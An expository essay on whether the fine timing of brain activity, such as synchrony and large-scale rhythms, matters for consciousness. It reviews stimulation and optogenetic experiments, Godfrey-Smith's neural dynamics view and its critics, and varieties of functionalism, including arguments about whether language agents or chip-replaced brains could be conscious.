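In *Working memory revived in older adults by synchronizing rhythmic brain circuits*, Reinhart and Nguyen (2019) tested 42 people in their twenties and 42 people aged 60 to 76. Participants had to remember a picture for a few seconds to notice small changes in the next one. The older group did worse and had weaker theta-band synchrony between frontal and temporal areas. After 25 minutes of stimulation designed to strengthen that synchrony, the older group's accuracy rose to about the level of the younger group, and the improvement lasted at least 50 minutes after the stimulation ended.

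In the comparison condition, the older participants received sham stimulation, which feels similar but delivers almost no current, so the amount of stimulation changed along with the timing. Polanía and colleagues (2012), in *The importance of timing in segregated theta phase-coupling for cognitive performance*, came closer to isolating the effect of timing. They applied 6 Hz currents over frontal and parietal areas while people did a memory task, keeping the frequency and sites the same but varying the phase difference between the currents. When the currents rose and fell together, people responded faster. When one current was 180 degrees behind the other, people responded more slowly than they did without stimulation.

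Even this design has a flaw, because changing the phase also changes where the current flows and how strong it is in each place. When the two stimulating electrodes are in phase, current flows from both of them to a third electrode, usually included as a return, and then back again. When they are in opposite phase, current flows into the head at one while it flows out at the other, so much of it passes between them. An experimenter who wants to change only the timing has to correct for this by placing the electrodes differently.

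The size of the effect on the brain is also uncertain. The skin and skull divert much of the current, and a person may feel a tingling at the stimulation frequency, which could itself influence the brain. The stimulation experiments make it plausible that the phase relation between brain areas affects memory. They are less informative about awareness, since a person can be just as aware of a picture they soon forget or take slightly longer to recognize.

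### Controlling when neurons fire

Optogenetics allows much finer control in animals. Researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, such as channelrhodopsin-2, and activate those neurons with pulses of light. The length, strength and spacing of the pulses largely determine how many extra spikes the neurons fire and when.

In *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly*, Histed and Maunsell (2013) trained mice to report when light had activated excitatory neurons in the visual cortex. Short, bright pulses packed the extra spikes into a few milliseconds, while long, dim pulses spread them over as much as 100 ms. The total amount of light predicted whether the mice detected a pulse. Short pulses gave them no advantage, and neither did splitting the light into trains of pulses at frequencies from the beta band to the gamma band.

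Over 100 ms, the average firing rate rose by only 1.1 spikes per second, or about one extra spike for every nine neurons. The number of extra spikes predicted behaviour, but their timing did not.

This is surprising, because single neurons do respond to the relative timing of their inputs. Several inputs usually have to coincide to make a cell fire, and its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can amplify inputs that arrive together. Histed and Maunsell explain the result by the noise in the cortex. If a neuron is completely quiet and needs ten units of input at once to fire, ten units together produce a spike, while ten units spread over ten moments produce nothing. Now suppose constant background input keeps the neuron near its threshold, so that each extra unit raises its chance of firing by one percentage point. Ten units then raise the expected number of spikes by 0.1, whether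 they arrive together or at ten different moments. The total number of spikes in a large population is therefore the same regardless of when the inputs arrived.

So the mice in this experiment behaved like the receiver that counts volleys over 100 ms, even though their neurons have some properties of a coincidence detector.

Other experiments support the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*, animals reported whether a faint striped pattern was present while laser pulses sometimes activated nearby neurons. The 10 ms pulses came at 35 Hz in 85% of the 56 sessions and at other rates between 15 and 50 Hz in the rest. The researchers found no significant differences in neural responses or behaviour between rates, so they pooled the sessions. But only about eight sessions used a rate other than 35 Hz, too few to rule out a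 modest effect.

The number of active cells clearly matters. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, mice could detect the activation of only about 14 cortical neurons with roughly ten spikes each, or 140 spikes in total. The paper compares this with an earlier estimate of about 60 neurons and 300 spikes. Its stimulation produced about twice as many spikes per neuron as in the earlier work, which makes detection easier, and the active neurons were closer together. So the amount of activity needed for detection depends on how that activity is distributed, at least in space.

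In *Optoception*, mice learned to use stimulation of their own brains as a cue. They made more correct choices as the frequency of the laser pulses rose from 4 Hz to 20 Hz, but this probably isn't evidence that timing matters, because the effect could come from the amount of stimulation. A one-second train contains 4 pulses at 4 Hz and 20 at 20 Hz, so a mouse that only counted pulses would do better at the higher frequency. The mice also improved as the number of pulses at 20 Hz rose from 1 to 20, and with stimulation in some brain regions they could detect a single pulse.

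In the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smells, experimenters have used holographically aimed light to make individual neurons fire single spikes with millisecond precision. Mice could detect a single spike in each of fewer than 20 neurons when the spikes were synchronous. Detection depended strongly on whether the neurons fired together, but not on when in the sniff they did so. Timing therefore affected behaviour with the number of spikes controlled, an effect that Histed and Maunsell looked for in the visual cortex and didn't find.

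These results are compatible because the bulb and the visual cortex have different circuits, and a handful of exactly timed spikes is a different signal from a faint increase in the firing of a large population. The experiments also tested only whether animals could detect the activation. The mice in Histed and Maunsell's task did not have to bind features or choose between competing objects, which are the functions that the best-known hypotheses assign to synchrony. Their result is evidence against the idea that synchronous spikes are always more effective, but it is almost no evidence against the binding hypothesis, which Godfrey-Smith described as very controversial in 2026.

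The best-supported causal claim is still that timing affects processing. Besides the olfactory results, there is good evidence from the pathway that feeds the visual cortex. Signals from the eye reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and many cortical cells respond best to edges at a particular angle. Kelly, Kremkow and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Thalamic Population Synchrony*, recorded from thalamic cells and fed their combined activity into a model of a cortical cell. They found that synchrony among the thalamic spikes contributes directly to this preference. An edge at the right angle crosses the fields of view of several thalamic cells at nearly the same moment, so their spikes arrive together. At other angles the spikes are more spread out, and the cortical cell responds less.

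These thalamic recordings came from anaesthetised animals. Spike timing still carried information about the angle of an edge that the animals presumably weren't aware of. So a neuron can respond to synchrony even when there is no visual experience for the synchrony to contribute to.

### Timing and what people see

An experiment on awareness has to change what people experience, or whether they experience anything. Helfrich and colleagues (2014) came closest to this in *Selective modulation of interhemispheric functional connectivity by HD-tACS shapes perception*. In their display, dots flash at two diagonally opposite corners of an imaginary square, then at the other two. People see the dots move either sideways or up and down, and the direction they see switches although the display stays the same. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field. Sideways motion crosses the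 middle of the display, so the two hemispheres must combine their information for a person to see it. Each hemisphere can handle up-and-down motion on its own.

The experimenters applied 40 Hz currents over the back of both hemispheres, either in phase or 180 degrees apart. EEG showed that in-phase stimulation increased gamma synchrony between the hemispheres and opposite-phase stimulation reduced it. The stimulation also affected which motion people saw. This fits the idea that synchrony helps the hemispheres combine what they receive. The display never changed, so the change was in experience itself, or at least in what people reported.

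The result is the best evidence that timing affects awareness, but it is fairly weak. Current applied to the scalp is hard to control, and people might report ambiguous motion differently without seeing it differently. If the result is right, it shows an effect on the content of experience. People were conscious of some motion in every condition, so the experiment doesn't suggest that anyone would lose consciousness without gamma synchrony.

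A coarse-grained functionalist can also accept the result, because the phase of the currents may have changed what people saw only by changing how well the hemispheres combined information.

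## The argument from brain-wide rhythms to experience

Experiments link the timing of brain rhythms to attention and memory more firmly than to awareness. Godfrey-Smith's case combines experimental evidence with the evolutionary history of nervous systems and a description of what experience is like. He calls his view the neural dynamics of subjectivity and presents its central claim as a conjecture.

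"Subjectivity" here means having a point of view. An animal gets one by sensing its surroundings, acting on them and linking the two. It also has to distinguish the effects of its own movements from events in the world. When you turn your head, for example, the image of the room sweeps across your eyes, but the room doesn't seem to move. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, notes that even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, uses some of its circuitry to make this distinction.

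A point of view is only half of his account. He thinks a robot with good senses could come close to having one, and that the remaining question would be what goes on inside its control system. This is where rhythms come in. Godfrey-Smith doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it has roughly five:

1. Nervous systems combine cell-to-cell signalling with large-scale rhythms that are partly distinct from it.
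2. In animals as distantly related as humans, flies and octopuses, these rhythms change with attention, sleep and anaesthesia.
3. A person's experience at any moment has many sides, including the focus of attention, background sensations, mood and energy level.
4. A brain-wide pattern that many influences modulate at once would have the same many-sided character.
5. So large-scale dynamics, in combination with cell-to-cell signalling, are probably part of the basis of experience.

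The conclusion is a proposed explanation of the premises and doesn't follow strictly from them, so it loses support wherever something else explains them equally well.

### Whether rhythms are more than signalling

According to Godfrey-Smith, the rhythms depend largely on movements of charged particles across cell membranes that are too weak to set off a spike, so they are not just the combined effect of many cells signalling to each other.

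This distinguishes rhythms from spikes, but not clearly from signalling, because the weak currents arise largely at synapses as effects of the signals that cells send each other. A description of every cell's charge over time would already include the rhythm, just as a record of when each spectator in a stadium stands up includes the wave that goes around the stands.

The argument may not need a sharper distinction. Suppose two identical cells have both been silent for the last 10 ms, but only one is at the excitable part of its cycle. A volley of signals that makes that cell fire has no effect on the other. To explain the difference, one would need to know the cells' phases as well as their connections and recent spikes. So the rhythm makes a functional difference even if it consists entirely of synaptic currents, though in that case copying the signalling, its timing and its effects on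 each cell would also copy the rhythm.

### What distant animals have in common

*Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (Godfrey-Smith, 2024) gives the evolutionary part of the case. Insects, vertebrates and octopuses belong to lineages that separated before complex behaviour, sensing or cognition evolved, so each lineage developed these capacities independently, in a very different kind of brain. Octopuses and bees have no cortex or thalamus, which figure in many explanations of human consciousness. But all three lineages kept large-scale dynamic patterns like those that seem linked to experience in humans. If an octopus has experiences, they must depend on something it shares with us, and these patterns are a candidate.

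Brain-wide rhythms are not the only feature that could explain why both octopuses and humans have experiences, because the two also share synapses, senses and the ability to learn. The argument also assumes that octopuses and bees probably have experiences. Birch (2021), in *The hatching of consciousness*, contrasts Godfrey-Smith with the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who assumes that brains were nonconscious long before they were conscious and that an animal controls its behaviour nonconsciously unless someone shows otherwise. On LeDoux's assumptions, finding the same rhythms in flies could be a reason to doubt that rhythms have much to do with experience.

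The comparison between lineages is better evidence that rhythms are useful. If attention evolved separately in each lineage and came to involve rhythms each time, rhythms may be a good way to organize attention, just as fish and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies because that shape works well in water. But the same pattern would appear if rhythms were only a by-product of attention. Even if rhythms are useful for attention, it doesn't follow that they contribute to experience.

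### Jellyfish and worms

Hydra, a small relative of jellyfish, has at most a few thousand neurons and no brain. Its neurons form four nets that spread through its body without overlapping and tend to be active rhythmically. If rhythms were enough for experience, Hydra would have experiences, which seems unlikely.

The neural dynamics view avoids this result because it requires more than rhythms. In his 2021 paper, Godfrey-Smith suggests that the earliest large-scale patterns served mainly to coordinate movement, and that patterns like Hydra's are specific to particular tasks. Later animals with a left and a right side had more integrated patterns, which vision and other senses could modulate at many points. He draws on a review by Harris Kaplan and Manuel Zimmer, who describe brain-wide activity that accompanies an animal's ongoing behaviour and occurs in "sensory" areas as well as "motor"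 ones.

So Hydra isn't a counterexample, but this reply attributes the difference between Hydra and a fly to the fly's integration and better senses, and a coarse-grained functionalist could give the same explanation without mentioning rhythms. A better test of whether rhythms add anything would compare an ordinary brain with one that was just as integrated but had no large-scale rhythms. Evolution doesn't seem to have produced the second kind, since rhythms occur throughout the animal kingdom.

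The nearest thing to a brain like ours that lacks only the rhythms is hypothetical. The biologist Gáspár Jékely has proposed that a "chemical brain" preceded nervous systems. Its cells broadcast many kinds of signalling molecule, and each kind affects whichever cells have the right receptor, so the cells need no projections to particular targets. Godfrey-Smith points out that signals would spread slowly by diffusion, and that such a brain would probably have less coherent oscillations. He concludes that it would do different things from a brain like ours. That supports his claim that materials affect function, but it also means the chemical brain can't serve as the comparison, because it would lack much more than rhythms.

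Birch raises a harder case than Hydra, the worm *C. elegans*. It sweeps its head from side to side to find out whether a smell is getting stronger, and adjusts its course. It therefore has a very simple way of distinguishing its own movements from changes in the world. It also has global brain dynamics, which help to regulate its behaviour and its cycle of sleep and waking. So the worm has simple versions of both features in Godfrey-Smith's account, yet it is easy to imagine all of this happening without any experience.

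Godfrey-Smith's answer is gradualism. He doesn't expect a sharp line between animals that have experience and animals that don't, and he compares experience with life. Viruses have some features of living things and lack others, and biologists learned to describe those features one by one without insisting that a virus is either alive or not. A worm might likewise have some of the features that make up experience in us. Birch thinks a materialist probably has to accept something like this, but he can't make sense of a creature that neither definitely feels something nor definitely feels nothing. Even if gradualism is coherent, it makes the worm less useful as evidence, because no one can use the worm to support the view or to refute it, even if they think the worm has no experience.

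### The driver's experiential profile

The step from rhythms to experience depends on what experience is like. Godfrey-Smith introduces the idea of an experiential profile, the total way things feel to someone at a moment. His main example, from the philosopher David Armstrong, is a driver on a long, dull road who daydreams, then "comes to" and realizes they have driven a long way without noticing.

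On one common reading, the daydream filled the driver's consciousness and the road was outside it. Armstrong thought the driver perceived the road consciously but was not introspectively aware of doing so. Godfrey-Smith thinks the road was always part of the driver's profile, in the background, along with the shape of the seat, the temperature, the time since the last meal and the driver's mood. If the seat had been harder, being that driver would have felt different, even though the driver attended only to the daydream.

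Some theorists believe that only one thing can be conscious at a time. They can explain the same facts in at least three ways:

- Attention might switch very quickly between the road, the song on the radio and the daydream.
- Tiredness might change how other things feel without itself being felt.
- The single thing in consciousness might be a summary, or "gist", of everything going on.

Godfrey-Smith replies with the example of a song stuck in the driver's head. The song gives a rhythm to the experience of the road and to some of the driver's actions, and the song and the road seem to be present together. He treats this as an observation, not a philosophical intuition, and grants that it could be wrong, because he couldn't tell from the inside if his attention were switching quickly between the two.

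Human experience plausibly has this breadth, but it is less certain that all experience does. Godfrey-Smith mentions a tradition in comparative psychology according to which even very complex animals can be rather disunified, with separate streams of sensory processing. If that's right, the unified profile might have developed late in our own lineage. A feature found mainly in humans would then be a poor guide to what humans, flies and octopuses share.

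### Evidence or analogy

Godfrey-Smith thinks brain activity has the right kind of structure to explain an experiential profile. A brain is full of spontaneous activity, including large-scale rhythms, and many things modulate that activity at once. If what an animal sees affects the state of its whole brain, then what it touches, how its body is positioned and how tired it is will tend to affect that state too. Together, these influences produce a single state with many aspects, like the driver's.

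But many things have a global state that several influences affect together. Wind, rain and a passing boat all affect the ripples on a pond at once, and nobody thinks the pond has experiences. Godfrey-Smith could answer that a pond has no point of view. That would exclude ponds, but it wouldn't show that rhythms matter in systems that do have a point of view. The firing rates of a million neurons also form a global state that sights, sounds and hunger affect together, whether or not the neurons fire rhythmically.

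The strength of this evidence depends on how much likelier the resemblance would be if rhythms were part of the basis of experience than if they weren't. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of finding brain-wide patterns that many influences modulate is 95% if rhythms are part of the basis and 90% if they are not. The second figure is high because any animal that has to take account of many things at once would need something similar. Someone who began with even odds should then multiply them by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise their confidence that rhythms are part of the basis from 50% to about 51%. The resemblance would be strong evidence only if such patterns were unlikely in a brain whose rhythms had nothing to do with experience.

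Moyal, Fekete and Edelman also match experience to brain dynamics, but without giving rhythms a special role. They propose that the contents of consciousness have the same structure as large-scale states of the system's dynamics, described at a coarse grain. This claim is stricter than Godfrey-Smith's because it requires experience and these states to correspond in structure, not just to both have many sides.

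A closer match could turn the analogy into evidence. Fazelpour and Thompson (2015), in *The Kantian brain*, recommend neurophenomenology, which uses careful descriptions of how people's experience varies to make sense of variation in their brain dynamics. Researchers could ask people to describe their mood, bodily sensations and surroundings at random moments, and test whether particular changes in a rhythm went with particular changes in the descriptions. If the rhythms predicted the descriptions better than firing rates did, the resemblance would be specific to rhythms. That would be far more informative than a general resemblance, though still a correlation.

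Godfrey-Smith himself questions how easily brain-wide rhythms can be matched to experience. Brains do a lot of work to combine colours with the right shapes, and sometimes get it wrong. If a global rhythm produced a unified profile automatically, that work would seem unnecessary. He suggests that simpler animals might have broad experiences that are less divided into distinct features. He also suspects that people tend to think of anything active as animate and therefore as somewhat mental, so a theory that emphasizes spontaneous brain activity may seem more explanatory than it is.

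In the 1990s, when synchronized rhythms were a popular candidate for the basis of consciousness, Chalmers asked why oscillations should give rise to experience at all. Birch objects that this question seems no easier to answer for global patterns than for local ones. Godfrey-Smith responds, in part, that some of the apparent gap comes from the difference between living through a process and describing it from the outside, a difference no theory could remove. If he is right, a remaining feeling of mystery isn't an objection to his view, but a feeling that the mystery has shrunk isn't much support for it either.

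### Flickering lights

Godfrey-Smith reports an objection from Block. Electric lights and other things in modern life flicker at various frequencies, which might affect the brain's oscillations. If those oscillations mattered a lot to consciousness, the effects on experience should be obvious, and they don't seem to be. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it in the published talk.

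The objection relies on two claims that need checking. One is that everyday flicker changes large-scale rhythms by more than their normal variation. The fly experiments give some reason for doubt, because the fly's own beta rhythm locked to the flicker of the object it attended to while a second object also flickered in view. A lamp that nobody attends to may therefore have little effect on rhythms beyond the visual system. This defence doesn't apply to a flickering object that a person watches closely, such as a screen.

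The other claim is that the change would be the kind that matters. Suppose two distant areas oscillate at 38 Hz, one 36 degrees behind the other, and a lamp pulls both to 40 Hz. Each cycle shortens from 26.3 ms to 25 ms. If the lag is due to a fixed delay of 2.63 ms, the phase difference grows only from 36 to about 38 degrees, so the relation between the areas is almost the same. Block's objection is therefore most damaging to theories that tie experience to an exact frequency, and less damaging to theories that tie it to the phase relation between areas.

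Researchers could test the objection with flicker too fast to see. If the flicker greatly shifted the phase relations between distant areas and people's experience stayed the same, that would be good evidence against Godfrey-Smith's view. Until someone does this, Block has identified an effect that the view seems to predict but that nobody has clearly observed.

### Electricity and chemistry

Block has suggested that another biological feature might matter to consciousness, the constant alternation between electrical signalling within neurons and chemical signalling across synapses. Godfrey-Smith thinks any fairly complex nervous system would almost inevitably work this way. A chemical brain would be slow, while a purely electrical one, whose cells passed current directly to each other, would be fast but might find it hard to learn, because chemical synapses are good at changing connections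 with experience. He doesn't count this against Block, since the alternation must have evolved for some reason, but he objects that Block hasn't explained why it should have anything to do with how things feel. A modulated global pattern, by contrast, at least resembles an experiential profile.

That advantage is small, because the resemblance it rests on is weak evidence. Otherwise the two proposals face similar problems. Both pick out a feature that is widespread in nervous systems, and in both cases we can explain why brains have it without mentioning consciousness.

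They differ more over timing. A signal could change from electrical to chemical and back in a brain whose distant regions were never synchronized. Block's proposal therefore gives no reason to treat large-scale rhythms as part of what makes a brain conscious, and his own objection about flickering lights doesn't apply to it.

### Why this is still functionalism

*AI and Consciousness* groups Godfrey-Smith with Block and Seth as people who emphasize biology, but that label covers quite different positions. In *Consciousness without biology*, Dung distinguishes biological substrate views, which require a conscious being to be made of the right kind of material, from biological function views, which require it to carry out certain fine-grained functions that happen to depend on biology. Dung lists system-wide synchronization or oscillation among those functions and cites Godfrey-Smith as a defender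 of this kind of view.

He seems to belong there, since he denies that two systems that did exactly the same things, inside and out, could differ in consciousness. In his argument, rhythms matter because they organize interactions between cells and let many influences shape one state. He would have no grounds for treating a device made of other materials differently if it had the same activity.

It is less clear how similar the activity would have to be. Suppose a network of flexible, water-filled tubes carried waves of pressure instead of electricity, and these waves affected when each valve opened. If the pattern of dependence matched a brain's at every relevant level of detail, a functionalist would have to accept that the tubes could support experience. Godfrey-Smith requires something "physically like" the brain's dynamics. His argument from degrees allows him to say that real tubes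 would never match closely enough, but he can't reject them just because they contain water.

His claim that experience has no biological function of its own is also compatible with functionalism. He thinks evolution built animals that act from a point of view, and that experience came with them. "Function" in that claim means an evolutionary purpose, while functionalism is about causal roles, which a process can have whether or not evolution selected it for them.

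Electromagnetic field theories are further from functionalism. Johnjoe McFadden and others hold that the brain's electromagnetic field is itself the seat of consciousness. Suppose an engineer could cancel the field without changing what any cell does. If experience is identical to the field, the person would lose their experiences but go on talking about them. On Godfrey-Smith's view, nothing that matters would have changed, because the field was having no effect. If cancelling the field did change how the cells behaved, both views could predict a change in experience. Field theories are therefore consistent with functionalism only to the extent that they give the field a causal role.

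Godfrey-Smith uses "biological naturalism" for the idea that biological details of nervous systems might make a difference to whether something has a mind. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses it for the stronger claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and that this prediction originally served to keep the organism alive. Each cell also has to keep itself alive, which it does by continually rebuilding its own parts. Some spikes, for example, seem to protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so its signalling isn't separate from its upkeep.

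Seth mentions that the brain might use fine-grained timing and electromagnetic fields, which fall outside computation in Turing's sense, but rhythms aren't central to his case. A machine with brain-like rhythms and no metabolism would fail Seth's condition, while Godfrey-Smith thinks suitable hardware might not have to be fully alive.

### Which timing the argument supports

The resemblance to an experiential profile gives little support to any grade of timing, because it requires only that one state depend on many influences. A system could reach a state that reflects a sight, a touch and a signal of hunger just by processing them in order.

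Godfrey-Smith might add that the influences must act together on a pattern that is already under way. This would make relative timing matter. If a sound and a touch arrive 50 ms apart and each affects the brain for 200 ms, their effects overlap. If everything took ten times as long, the gap would be 500 ms and each effect would last two seconds, so they would still overlap.

Suppose that molecules released together in the chemical brain reach their targets at times spread over two seconds. They couldn't sustain a 40 Hz rhythm, because their arrivals would be spread across 80 cycles, but they might sustain a rhythm with a 20-second cycle. So coherence fails when the spread is too large relative to the cycle, not simply because the molecules are slow.

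The only hint that absolute timing matters to experience is that attention involves the beta band in both flies and humans. Experience may need a rhythm of about that speed, but the shared frequency could equally result from similar cells. A rhythm's frequency depends partly on how slowly inhibition wears off, and flies and humans may have inherited similar inhibitory machinery.

The experiments on attention, perception and memory support phase-locking, but the description of experience gives it almost no support. The patterns in Kaplan and Zimmer's review span the brain and respond to many influences at once, yet they need not oscillate. A functionalist could therefore agree with Godfrey-Smith that a moment's experience depends on a single, widely integrated state of the brain, and doubt that the state has to be rhythmic.

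## The case that coarse roles are enough

A functionalist can agree that a moment's experience depends on a widely integrated state of the brain and still think that fine timing is irrelevant to that experience. The usual reason is that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on the details of how they do it. This can mean at least three things. Input-output functionalists look only at a system's overall responses, and coarse-grained functionalists look at its broad internal roles. On a third view, which we can call part-by-part, it is enough that each small part, such as a neuron, responds to its inputs as the original part would, whatever happens inside it.

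People often conflate these claims. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020), for example, says that integrated information theory distinguishes a network with feedback loops from a loop-free network that implements the same function, while functionalism does not. Input-output functionalism does treat the two networks as the same. But the paper takes its definition of functional organization from Chalmers, who describes the brain neuron by neuron, and at that grain the two networks have different functional organizations.

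Three imaginary systems show how the claims come apart. One is Blockhead, the computer that looks up each response in a spreadsheet.

| System | Overall responses like a person's | Broad roles like a person's | Responses match part by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockhead | Yes | No | No |
| A machine that selects and broadcasts information but behaves unlike a person | No | Yes | No |
| A brain with a chip in place of every neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

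The chip brain meets all three standards, so anyone who accepts either of the other claims must also accept the part-by-part view. That view doesn't imply either of the others, so an argument that concerns only the chip brain doesn't support the claim that Blockhead is conscious or that a workspace is enough.

### Input and output alone

Pelczar argues for input-output functionalism in two stages, first for cognition (believing, wanting, reasoning) and then for consciousness. David Armstrong and David Lewis held earlier versions, in which they defined all mental states, including experiences, as states with a certain role in producing behaviour. Pelczar makes a weaker claim about experience. He thinks a law of nature ties it to input and output, as a law might tie heat to friction.

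His causal argument about cognition starts from the ordinary idea that beliefs and desires directly cause the behaviour we take as evidence of them. He argues that the direct cause of that behaviour is the way the brain's output depends on its input, so beliefs and desires are input-output properties. An evolutionary argument supports the same conclusion. Natural selection favoured brains for their cognitive abilities, and it favoured them because these brains made bodies behave in advantageous ways, so the wiring mattered mainly through the behaviour it produced.

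Pelczar acknowledges a gap in both arguments. Thinking might consist partly in how a brain produces behaviour, not just in the fact that it does. He replies that nobody has given a good reason to think any particular inner property is necessary. One candidate is efficiency, which Blockhead lacks. If its senses had only two possible states and it updated ten times a second, then after 30 seconds there would be 2<sup>300</sup> possible histories, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each history might need its own spreadsheet. Pelczar agrees that nobody could build such a thing. But warm-blooded animals still regulate their body temperature even though they spend more energy on it than cold-blooded animals do, and Blockhead might likewise think, though inefficiently.

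For consciousness, Pelczar adapts Chalmers's thought experiment with the switch. Blocky has a brain exactly like yours, except that a set of spreadsheets replaces the visual cortex and sends the rest of the brain whatever your visual cortex would have sent. A switch swaps the spreadsheets for your real visual cortex. Flipping it doesn't change how Blocky's brain as a whole responds to input, so by the first stage of the argument, Blocky's beliefs don't change. If his visual experience changed, he would still believe that it hadn't. Pelczar thinks that no sane and sober person could make such a mistake about a sudden, dramatic change. He concludes that Blocky's experience stays the same. Since Blocky's brain after the switch is physically just like yours, his experience before the switch was like yours too.

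Blocky keeps some of the brain's timing. If a cell elsewhere in the brain fires only when signals from the visual cortex and another area arrive within 5 ms of each other, the spreadsheets' signals have to arrive within that window, or the rest of the brain would respond differently. Phase-locking between the visual cortex and other areas could therefore survive, at least in the signals that pass between them. Only the rhythms inside the visual cortex are necessarily lost. The full Blockhead has no separate areas to lock together, and the only timing that matters is at the senses and the muscles.

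The argument is weakest where its two stages connect. In the first, Pelczar makes belief a matter of how a brain's output depends on its input. In the second, he relies on our being very good at knowing our own experiences. But if a set of spreadsheets could sustain the belief "my vision hasn't changed", then having that belief is poor evidence of having any visual experience. A fine-grained functionalist can accept everything Pelczar says about belief and still hold that such beliefs can be wrong about experience.

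### Broad roles inside the system

Coarse-grained functionalists don't count Blockhead as conscious, because they care about what goes on inside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, give an unusually explicit version based on global workspace theory. On their reading of the theory, a system is conscious just in case:

1. it contains modules that process information in parallel;
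2. the modules' representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the activity of the modules and the state of the workspace influence which ones get in;
3. the workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, partly to make them more coherent;
4. it broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many of the modules.

The conditions imply an order, since a representation has to enter the workspace before the workspace can broadcast it. They include nothing about durations or phases.

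Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base this list on the benefits of a workspace, which they identify as sorting important information from unimportant, keeping an agent's picture of the world coherent, coordinating the modules, and catching errors. They include a feature only if it helps to explain these benefits. In the human brain, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden surge in which one pattern of neural activity suppresses its rivals. They doubt that coherent action or efficient processing requires such a surge, so they leave ignition off the list.

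They also use thought experiments in which they alter a conscious system and ask whether it would still be conscious. Human working memory holds about seven items. If yours grew to hold ten thousand, you would presumably be conscious of more rather than lose consciousness, so a small workspace isn't essential. Similarly, adding a module that can send information to the workspace but can't receive any surely wouldn't end consciousness, so the workspace doesn't have to broadcast to every module.

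Their main application is to language agents, programs that use a language model to form plans and act on them. They redesign agents that Park and colleagues built to live in a simulated town, so that separate modules for perception, for belief, and for desires and plans feed a central workspace. A function periodically picks 50 items that may enter the workspace. Ten are the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. They conclude that an agent like this would be conscious if global workspace theory is true. None of their conditions concerns how often the function has to run.

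Some workspace theorists seem to agree that the neural details are optional. Stanislas Dehaene is probably the theory's leading advocate. *AI and Consciousness* reports that he and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Supporters of the theory also predicted brief synchrony when people see an image. The two claims are compatible if broadcasting is what matters for consciousness and synchrony is how broadcasting shows up in a human brain.

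Verdicts about whether a system is conscious depend heavily on the choice of grain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* weights evidence about a system at several levels of description by one's confidence that each level is the one that matters. Its illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on those weights and on how one interprets the evidence. The paper presents these figures to show sensitivity to assumptions, not as a measured range.

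### Each part's inputs and outputs

According to Pelczar, most functionalists hold something like the part-by-part view, with neurons as the parts. The best argument for this view is Chalmers's thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons with chips one at a time, and the person's judgments never change. This argument is better than the one about Blocky because the chips preserve the brain's causal structure down to its neurons, so someone who thinks that beliefs depend on inner wiring can accept that the person's beliefs stay the same.

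The view's implications for timing depend on what counts as a neuron's output. Suppose the surgeon replaces every cell in population A, which sends out a volley of spikes every 25 ms. If each chip spikes exactly when its neuron would have, the volleys continue, B's volleys still follow 2.5 ms later, and a receiver that needs the two to coincide still fires. If each chip instead spikes 40 times a second at irregular moments, it has the right firing rate, but the volleys disappear. These chips don't do the neurons' job, because the receiver responds to the timing of spikes as well as their rate. If neurons also affect each other through weak currents that never set off a spike, the chips have to reproduce those too.

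Applied strictly, then, the part-by-part view already includes any timing that another part of the brain responds to. It is coarse only about what happens inside a neuron. So a defender of broad roles can't use the neuron-replacement argument to show that a mind doesn't need synchrony, because the replacement preserves synchrony at every stage.

### Animals with different brains

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block named two opposite mistakes that a theory of mind can make: liberalism, which is ascribing mental properties to things that don't have them, and chauvinism, which is withholding them from things that have them.

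A fine-grained theory seems likely to be chauvinist. If consciousness required 40 Hz synchrony between the frontal and the visual cortex, octopuses and bees could not be conscious, however they behaved, because they have no cortex. A theory about perceiving, selecting and broadcasting information would allow that they might be.

However, the requirements for a particular anatomy and an exact frequency are what exclude these animals. Godfrey-Smith proposed large-scale dynamics as a criterion partly because distantly related animals share them. A theory that required stable phase relations between distant parts of whatever brain an animal has could include flies, bees and octopuses. Coarse theories can also be chauvinist. An animal with separate streams of sensory processing might have no single workspace in which its representations compete, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions would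 then exclude it, however rhythmic its brain was.

The charge is harder to answer when it concerns merely possible minds. Block imagined Martians whose psychology works differently from ours. Suppose their brains have no large-scale rhythms, but they avoid injury, nurse their wounds and complain about pain. Godfrey-Smith could say that their behaviour shows they have a point of view, and that what it feels like to be them, if anything, is a further question. That is consistent, but it means doubting the pain of creatures who show every outward sign of it. Many functionalists were drawn to the theory in large part because it avoided that sort of doubt.

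### A difference of a millisecond

Suppose two brain areas oscillate at 40 Hz in perfect synchrony, and an experimenter delays one of them by a millisecond at a time. Each delay shifts its phase by 14.4 degrees, so after 12 delays the areas are almost exactly in opposite phase. If experience required synchrony between them, it would have to disappear at one of these steps. But it is hard to believe that a single millisecond's delay could end it.

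The most natural reply is that a small difference may affect what an experience is like without settling whether there is one. Godfrey-Smith's claim that an extra millisecond makes an experience different doesn't imply that it is any less an experience. The existence of experience could depend on something larger, such as whether the brain has any brain-wide pattern for its senses and moods to modulate. Godfrey-Smith (2026) considers a similar division between thinking and feeling. He suggests that what a nervous system contributes to cognition may be rather fine-grained, while it makes a big difference to whether felt experience is possible.

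If exact lags affect only the character of experience, a machine with the wrong lags might still be conscious, in a somewhat different way. So anyone who uses timing to deny that a machine has any experience needs to point to a difference much larger than a millisecond.

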